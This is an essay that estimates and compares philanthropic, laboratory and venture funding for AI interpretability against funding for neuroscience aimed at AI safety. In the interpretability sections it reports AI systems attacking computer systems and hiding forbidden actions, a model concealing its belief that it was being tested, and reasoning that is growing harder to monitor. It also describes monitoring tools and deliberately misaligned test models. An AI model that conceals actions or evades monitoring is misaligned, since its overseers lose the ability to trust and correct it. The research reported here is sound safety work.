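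Titles and general support can hide relevant work, however. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, list authors from AI companies, universities and non-profits, including Apollo Research and FAR.AI. If all of the $919,000 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for FAR.AI in 2025 had paid for interpretability, the field's share of that round would have been about 3.5%. A range of 1% to 10% allows for more hidden work at other funders:

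Low: 1% × $550 million = $5.5 million

High: 10% × $550 million = $55 million

The range excludes government money, though governments also fund interpretability. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, employs a lead for model transparency. The range also excludes whatever Astera gives Simplex, because Astera is not among the bulletin's funders. Counting that money would raise the low estimate by 18% for each $1 million.

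Philanthropic funding may have grown quickly since then. The bulletin's forecasts for 2026 add up to about $1.8 billion, including $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, $350 million from the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation. At the same shares, interpretability would receive $18 million to $180 million. These forecasts are rough. For example, the forecast for the Survival and Flourishing Fund was $30 million, but the fund's main round alone came to more than twice that.

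Schmidt Sciences, a foundation funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, has opened a pilot programme for interpretability. It wants methods that detect when a language model is deceptive and then steer its reasoning away from deception. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026) lists grants of $300,000 to $1 million per project over one to three years. A single $1 million grant spent in one year would be more than double the low strict estimate for all safety-motivated neuroscience. Schmidt Sciences says good results could lead to a much larger investment.

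The largest recent grant is harder to classify. In 2026 Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to Resolution, an alignment research organisation that merged with Timaeus. Resolution describes the work as alignment theory and experiments, so at most part of it is interpretability. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides the grant into a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs, but gives no period. The base alone exceeds ten years of neuroscience funding at the highest strict estimate.

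### The laboratories' own teams

AI companies pay for much of interpretability research. Their yearly spending is roughly the number of people working on it multiplied by the yearly cost of employing each person and running their experiments.

Author lists give a starting point for estimating the number of people. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) has 20 authors at Anthropic, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and colleagues, 2025) has eight at Google DeepMind. Some of the Anthropic authors may spend most of their time on other work, and the lists omit colleagues who did not contribute to these two publications and everyone at other companies. The low case therefore uses these 28 people, and the high case assumes 150 across all the leading laboratories.

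Costs per person are also assumptions. The low case allows $500,000 a year for pay and overheads and $250,000 for computing. The high case allows $1 million for each:

Low: 28 × ($500,000 + $250,000) = $21 million

High: 150 × ($1 million + $1 million) = $300 million

Shares in a fast-growing company could raise pay even further. Resolution says it pays well above the non-profit norm but cannot match the equity that leading laboratories offer. Computing can be expensive too, because the method that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed requires training two extra copies of the model under study.

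### Goodfire and venture investment

Investors have put far more into one interpretability company, Goodfire, than philanthropists have probably spent on safety-motivated neuroscience under the strict count. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* reported the company's first large round in April 2025, less than a year after it began, with Anthropic among the investors. The company raised another $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. Eric Schmidt, who also funds interpretability as a philanthropist, personally invested in that round.

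Companies usually spend such money over several years. If Goodfire spends the $200 million over two to four years, that is $50 million to $100 million a year. Some of that will go to products, and spending by other interpretability companies would add to the total.

Goodfire's value comes partly from demand that brain research doesn't have. In summer 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches, its leaders spoke to Goodfire several times. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI considered paying at least four times Goodfire's February valuation. That money would go to Goodfire's shareholders, so it would not count as research spending. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations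 that will evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company.

The table combines the three layers, in millions of dollars a year.

| Layer | Low | High | Status and period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic grants | 5.5 | 55 | Estimated share of money given in 2025 |
| Laboratories' own teams | 21 | 300 | Estimated yearly cost, from publications in 2025 and 2026 |
| Goodfire | 50 | 100 | Money raised in 2025 and 2026, spread over two to four years |
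| **Total** | **76.5** | **455** | |

Most of the uncertainty in the total comes from the laboratories, so a reliable count of their interpretability staff would improve the estimate more than further searches of grant lists.

### Comparing like with like

The fairest comparison is between philanthropic funding for interpretability and the strict count of neuroscience funding, because both consist of gifts meant mainly for AI safety. The strict count is $0.4 million to $10.1 million a year. Interpretability receives about 14 times as much if both low estimates are right, and about 5 times as much if both high estimates are.

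| Interpretability money divided by neuroscience money | Both low | Both high | Most extreme combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic interpretability, strict count | 14 | 5.4 | 0.5 to 138 |
| All interpretability, broad count | 1.2 | 2.6 | 0.4 to 7.2 |
| All interpretability, broad count without Astera's programmes | 23 | 30 | 5.1 to 134 |
| Philanthropic interpretability, broad count | 0.09 | 0.3 | 0.03 to 0.9 |

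In the first row, safety-motivated neuroscience has more funding than interpretability only if its strict count is near the top of its range and the interpretability figure is near the bottom of its own. That is unlikely, since the strict count is probably below $5 million. With the funding expected for 2026, interpretability would have more in every combination.

On the broad count, the result depends on whether Astera's two programmes are included. Without them, interpretability has at least five times as much money as neuroscience. With them, interpretability still has more if both estimates are low or both are high, but across all combinations it has anywhere from less than half as much to about seven times as much. If only philanthropic money counts on both sides, including Astera completely reverses the result, and neuroscience leads in every combination for 2025. On the 2026 forecasts,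 neuroscience would no longer be certain to lead.

That reversal should carry little weight because Astera's programmes have several purposes besides safety, whereas the interpretability estimate includes only money from AI safety funders and excludes gifts made mostly for other reasons. The first row is a better guide to how much people have given specifically to make AI safer.

### What interpretability money has bought

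Natural language autoencoders are among the field's most useful recent products. They translate a model's activations, which are long lists of numbers, into ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with two copies of the model under study. One copy receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other receives only the description and reconstructs the activation from it. The researchers train both copies to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

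This training doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main findings with other methods. When they examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which Claude believed someone was testing it but didn't say so. The researchers also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than those without it, and could succeed even without seeing the data that had made the model misbehave.

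Lad and colleagues also described neurons in English, but they had to test their descriptions on a digital twin of the monkey's visual cortex. At Anthropic, researchers compare the reconstruction with an activation from the real network, and they can test a description by changing the activation and seeing what the model does. This better access makes it much easier to find out when an explanation is wrong.

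Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested a simpler tool, the model's own neurons, which need no extra training. The neurons they selected detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in models that had received further training. Most of the methods they tested for removing hazardous knowledge from a model seemed to hide it instead.

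### Anthropic's change of priorities

For years, the main goal of Anthropic's interpretability team was to explain completely how a neural network works by breaking it into understandable parts and describing how they interact. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

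Lindsey acknowledges that a complete account has proved difficult, but also describes urgent demand for the team's help. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to find out. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic now uses monitors supported by tools that translate activations into text, although the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

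Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. Smith and colleagues described moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that matter directly for a safe transition to AGI, and regularly testing whether the work is succeeding. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda said that Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell when it was being tested had influenced his thinking.

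Sceptics of safety-motivated neuroscience can point out that two leading teams had complete access to the networks they studied and still gave up full explanation as their main goal. Neuroscientists have much worse access to a more complicated network, and their experiments take longer. Anthropic's team wants results within 18 months, whereas the Amaranth roadmap allowed seven years.

The lesson depends on why full explanation was hard. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread some of the early evidence. In one vision model, the same neuron fired for car fronts as well as for cats' faces, which led many researchers to conclude that networks put unrelated concepts in the same neuron when they run out of neurons. Cammarata blames much of the confusion on that model's design and on weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same model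 size and training data, he found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. He thinks researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and his employer, Goodfire, would benefit if it were true. Shone and Dunlap offer some independent support, since they also argue that single neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed. But understanding most neurons individually would not by itself explain how they produce a decision together. If AI models do turn out to be readable, safety donors have more reason to fund interpretability directly, which does not help the case for studying brains.

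A better reply from supporters of brain research is that the two fields answer different questions. Interpretability can reveal what an AI system is trying to do, but not which motives its makers should have given it. Steven Byrnes's research on social drives concerns those motives and doesn't require a complete explanation of the brain. Fully explaining a large language model would be neither necessary nor sufficient for his research to succeed.

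The best argument for spreading money across different approaches is that slower research needs other backers now that two leading interpretability teams focus on near-term work. A digital twin adds little variety, because it is one more large network to interpret. Research on innate drives adds more, because its success depends on different data and ideas.

Variety does not require equal spending, though, and interpretability research is much cheaper to start. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* describes two grants from July 2023, $25,000 to the researcher Joseph Bloom and $2,500 to the website Neuronpedia. Together they would cover less than 0.2% of the roadmap's estimate for a first mouse connectome. Bloom's grant paid for six months of work, and he and Neuronpedia later produced tools that interpretability researchers now use widely. Manifund chose these examples to attract donors, so the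 results are not typical.

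## Whether a small pool means a neglected one

Charitable funders often use neglectedness, meaning how few resources a problem receives, as a guide to how much one more dollar would do. The reasoning assumes diminishing returns, since donors and researchers tend to take the most promising opportunities first. The first good study of whether brain recordings make an image classifier harder to fool, for example, will probably be more informative than the fiftieth. On this view safety-motivated neuroscience looks attractive, because it receives at most about $10 million a year on a strict count.

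The strict count classifies money by the funder's motive, but returns diminish with all the research on a question, whoever pays for it. A map of the hypothalamus shows the same circuits whether its funder hoped to treat obesity or to align AI. If medical and scientific funders already pay for much of the research AI safety needs, the pool can be tiny without the problem being neglected.

Estimates of how fast returns fall are scarce. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the sceptical memo on emulation, comes closest. It guesses that $10 million spent before AGI would bring emulation forward by 0.15 months, $100 million by 0.3 months, and $1 billion by 0.5 months. The estimated reduction in risk per dollar falls 30-fold over that range, and the memo concludes that $10 million might be worth spending but $1 billion would not. In these guesses, returns are roughly logarithmic,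 meaning that each tenfold increase in spending adds about the same benefit.

### A simple model

Suppose the benefit B to AI safety grows with the logarithm of all the money spent on useful brain research:

B = k log(x + sN)

Here x is safety-motivated money per year, N is general neuroscience spending per year, and s is the fraction of N that serves safety as well as x does. The constant k reflects how promising the research is. The value of one more safety-motivated dollar is the slope of this curve:

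dB/dx = k ÷ (x + sN)

The value is therefore proportional to 1/(x + sN). For illustration, x could be $10 million, near the top of the strict count, and N could be $10 billion, near the NIH's yearly spending on neuroscience.

- If s = 0, the value is proportional to 1/10, counting in millions of dollars.
- If s = 0.1%, ordinary neuroscience contributes $10 million and the value halves to 1/20.
- If s = 1%, it contributes $100 million and the value falls 11-fold to 1/110.

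So the pool no longer looks neglected if even a very small part of ordinary neuroscience is useful for safety. The exact size of the pool would also matter less. If the pool were $1 million instead of $10 million, the next dollar would be worth ten times as much if s is zero, but only 9% more if s is 1%. A donor who wants to know whether the field is neglected would learn more from an estimate of s than from a better count of the grants.

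A different definition of N would not change this, because only the product sN matters. The emulation memo puts global funding for basic neuroscience at about $0.5 billion a year, which looks low when the BRAIN Initiative alone has $429 million. But if N is $0.5 billion, an s of 2% gives the same $10 million.

The model can also compare brain research with interpretability, which receives up to about $55 million a year in philanthropic grants. If the two fields were equally promising and nobody else paid for useful work in either, a dollar for brain research would do 5.5 times as much as a dollar for interpretability. That advantage would disappear once s reached 0.45%.

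Knowledge also lasts, and the yearly figures don't account for that. If the NIH's neuroscience spending rose steadily from $4.2 billion in 2008 to $10.5 billion in 2024, it totalled about $125 billion. Five years of safety-motivated funding at $10 million a year comes to $50 million. With those totals, an s of 0.04% would halve the value of the next dollar, although some of the older research is no longer useful.

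Logarithmic returns are a poor model for large projects. Half the budget for a brain map might buy only microscopes, so an extra dollar can achieve little when a field has too little money to finish the project. According to Neurotech Futures, a focused research organization typically starts with $50 million to $100 million for five to seven years, or about $7 million to $20 million a year. One such organization could use up the whole pool, even at the highest strict estimate.

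The model also treats ordinary neuroscience only as a substitute for safety-motivated work, but it can also make that work cheaper. The Enigma Project, for example, relies on the publicly funded MICrONS data. A large N therefore benefits a donor who pays researchers to use existing data to study new questions, but not one who pays to collect similar data again.

### Tools, maps and motives

Recording tools overlap most with ordinary neuroscience, because a better electrode is as useful for studying epilepsy as for building a digital twin. Mineault, quoted in Neurotech Futures, credits a new generation of Neuropixels probes, which quadrupled throughput, with making Enigma's recordings possible. If a quarter of the BRAIN Initiative's 2026 budget paid for tools that safety researchers could use, that would be about $107 million, or 1% of the NIH's neuroscience spending. Companies build recording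 devices too, and Neurotech Futures counted more than $700 million of investment in 25 makers of implanted brain-computer interfaces during part of 2026.

Wiring diagrams are a mixed case. In their Institute for Progress proposal, Marblestone and Payne note that nobody has mapped the full reward circuitry of any mammal. The most detailed maps cover pieces of cortex and leave out the deeper regions that supply rewards. Marblestone and Payne expect private companies not to do this work, because a drug company could not capture most of the benefit of an open map. They add that academic laboratories cannot assign dozens of engineers to one goal for five years. These points suggest a low s.

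But they also say that medicine needs the maps just as urgently, since autism, schizophrenia and major depression may involve subtle differences in the brain's long-range wiring. Public money is already paying for the methods. HigherGov, a database of US government awards, lists a federal grant to test a mapping method, based on expansion microscopy, on brain samples larger than a cubic millimetre, about ten times the current limit. So s may be high for a mouse connectome, though it is probably much lower for unusually social species such as the prairie vole.

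Research on the circuits of social drives overlaps least. Steven Byrnes believes that nearly all neuroscientists with a talent for AI study the brain's learning systems, and look at the hypothalamus and brainstem only where these connect to the parts that learn. They study how a reward changes what an animal learns, whereas he wants to know how the brain calculates the reward. Even here, s is above zero, because psychiatrists have their own reasons to study empathy and aggression.

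Few other funders also support tests of whether brain data make AI safer. General research produces some of these tests, but usually without the harder comparison with adversarial training, which a medical funder has no reason to pay for.

The table gives each kind of work an illustrative s, again with x = $10 million and N = $10 billion.

| Kind of work | Illustrative s | Useful ordinary research per year | Value of the next dollar, compared with no overlap |
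|---|---|---|---|
| Recording tools | 1% | $100 million | 9% |
| Wiring diagrams | 0.1% | $10 million | 50% |
| Social drives, and tests of brain data in AI | 0.01% | $1 million | 91% |

The table's order is more reliable than its numbers. The table also treats each kind of work as if it received the whole $10 million. If only $1 million a year went to social drives, $1 million of useful ordinary research would halve the value of the next dollar instead of reducing it by 9%.

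A low s alone does not make research worth funding, because the model also contains k. Tests may show that adversarial training works better than using brain data and costs less. That finding would be useful and fairly cheap to get, but more money for brain data research of this kind would then be worth little, however neglected it was.

### What evidence could fix s

Nobody appears to have measured s. The most direct method would be to give alignment researchers descriptions of neuroscience grants, hide who funded them, and ask how much each would help with a specific safety question. A random sample would work badly because, if one grant in a thousand were useful, a sample of 1,000 would have about a 37% chance of containing no useful grants. It would be better to search first for relevant subjects, such as the hypothalamus or adversarial images, rate those grants closely, and take a smaller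 sample from the rest.

Rejected applications would provide another test. The Foresight Institute wanted to support 12 projects beyond its first ten but lacked the money. For that sort of work, s is high if most of the 12 later found funding from people with no interest in AI safety, and low if most never happened. Foresight could find out by contacting the applicants.

Researchers could also train one AI model on recordings from public archives and another on recordings made specially for a safety experiment, then compare the models' robustness. If the public recordings worked equally well, donors would have little reason to pay for more. If the special recordings worked much better, that would be evidence that ordinary neuroscience leaves a gap.

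### Why the large funders have stayed out

No large AI safety funder appears to have published a reason for rejecting brain research as such, so outsiders have to infer their reasons from what they have said about related decisions.

In 2016, Open Philanthropy gave money to Ed Boyden's laboratory partly because the project seemed "unlikely to be funded through other sources". This neglectedness argument was about neuroscience, not AI safety. If Dario Amodei is right that neuroscience would matter little for AI, there is much less reason to fear that brain research will speed up AI or to hope that it will make AI safer.

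Good Ventures, which pays for many of the same organisation's grants, said in 2024 that it no longer planned to enter new causes by default. The subjects it declined included research on whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration, which the grantmaking staff had wanted to explore. Good Ventures would probably have declined a programme of neuroscience for AI safety for the same reason. If so, the lack of money from Good Ventures reflects its limited attention rather than a judgement on the science.

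Individuals have raised more detailed objections. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that AI systems built after AGI would redo most of today's work on emulation much faster. It adds that researchers can already study human values by interviewing people, and that language models have learned a great deal about those values from human writing. But it accepts that any useful findings about reward circuits would arrive long before a finished emulation. Its estimates of poor value for money therefore apply to emulation and are only weak evidence about the value of research on social drives.

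The fear that partial emulations would speed up AI is a reason not to fund emulation research, even if money is available. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* compares partial emulations to AI safety research that worked on early versions of AGI. It blames that research for speeding up AI without solving alignment. Byrnes replied in the comments that funders should ask what a project makes possible, regardless of its label.

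Foresight, which funds brain research, leaves general alignment research to others and sees the absence of large funders from neurotechnology as a reason to enter the field. The Amaranth roadmap's fallback argument, that the tools would help medicine even if they did not help AI safety, is less persuasive for a safety donor. The more useful a tool is to medicine, the more likely a medical funder is to pay for it, and the less a safety donor adds.

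The absence of large funders would be a warning if they had studied the proposals and rejected them. The little they have published suggests that most never looked closely. Open Philanthropy did discuss AI risk in 2016, but that was eight years before the Amaranth roadmap appeared.

### Can small grants redirect larger ones?

Supporters of small programmes can argue that the size of N is an opportunity. Suppose a $50,000 grant persuades a laboratory to spend 5% of a $2 million public grant on a safety question. The donor has redirected $100,000 of public money, twice the amount donated. If there was an even chance that the laboratory would have done this anyway, the expected amount falls to $50,000. On this view, donors should look for areas where public spending is high and redirecting a little of it is cheap.

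Documented examples do not show small philanthropic grants leading to larger funding for safety research. The Foresight Institute describes its grant for measuring neurons in *C. elegans* as seed funding for a much larger project, but names no larger grant that followed. Forest Neurotech, which also started with philanthropic money, is a better-documented case. Neurotech Futures reports that, before Merge Labs launched, Forest won a grant from ARIA, a British government research agency, to test its ultrasound device in people. A philanthropic start can therefore attract far larger sums, but this money went to medical devices and brain-computer interfaces, not to any stated safety research.

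Federal funding likewise followed Open Philanthropy's gifts for expansion microscopy. Other laboratories and funders developed the technique in between, so the gifts may have sped up the federal funding or had no effect on it.

Written arguments may redirect money more cheaply than experiments. Marblestone and Payne cited the Amaranth roadmap when they asked Congress for $150 million. A White House report, *Science: A New Golden Age*, has since used brain mapping as an example of work that needs a sustained engineering team, according to Neurotech Futures. But the quoted passage justifies this on scientific grounds, and neither document shows that any public money has gone towards a safety question.

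The most plausible route is to add a small safety experiment to a project that someone else already funds. For example, if Stanford agreed, a safety donor could pay for participants in Stanford's Digital Brain Project to spend a few extra hours looking at adversarial images. The donor would not have to buy scanners or persuade the main funders that AI safety matters.

### New money from AI wealth

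Fortunes made from AI may bring $37 billion to $100 billion a year into philanthropy, according to an estimate by the writer Nan Ransohoff reported in Neurotech Futures. If donors gave $50 billion a year and 0.1% of it went to safety-motivated neuroscience, the field would receive $50 million a year, about five times the highest strict estimate. Ransohoff expects a shortage of organizations able to spend the money well. Neuroscience is better prepared than some fields because Convergent Research has already put $400 million into about a dozen focused research organizations, including E11 Bio.

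The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, is the largest new source with published plans. In March 2026 it set a goal of investing at least $1 billion over the following year, and it has since said it is well on its way. The money includes early spending towards a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", its term for preparing society for the risks of AI. It has not said how many years the $25 billion will cover.

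The Foundation's largest announced spending on brain research is for medicine. *AI for Alzheimer's* (Trefethen, 2026) described more than $100 million in grants that the Foundation was finalising for six research institutions. Part of the work will use brain organoids, small lab-grown clumps of brain tissue, to see how combinations of genetic and environmental risks lead to disease. Neither count includes this money because its purpose is to treat dementia, with AI as a tool.

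In September the Foundation announced over $125 million more for open scientific datasets. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) argue in *Public Data for Health* that some valuable datasets will never exist unless a philanthropist pays for them, because no single institution has enough reason to create them. Marblestone and Payne say almost the same about connectomes. The examples of funded projects concern drug absorption, records of failed drugs, and cancer vaccines, but a brain map could also fit the programme. It would qualify as health research, so neither count would include it unless the Foundation also gave AI safety as a reason.

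AI resilience is the most likely source of safety-motivated money. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba reported that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants. It chose four areas with "large, near-term risks and immediate impact": biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. For model safety, Zaremba wants independent evaluators, public systems for checking deployed models, and advances in alignment science. Brain research could fit under alignment science, but he does not mention it, and the emphasis on near-term risks counts against work that may take seven years.

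The three announcements total at least $355 million, and none names any brain research meant to make AI safer. For now, the new money increases N but not x.

If safety donors did add $50 million a year, the effect would depend on what they bought. Under the illustrative figures, the value of the next dollar would fall by about 31% for recording tools, where most of the money already comes from ordinary neuroscience, and by more than 80% for research on social drives and tests of brain data. A donor who expects the new money to reach neuroscience therefore has more reason to fund those last two areas before it arrives, and less reason to hurry to fund tools.
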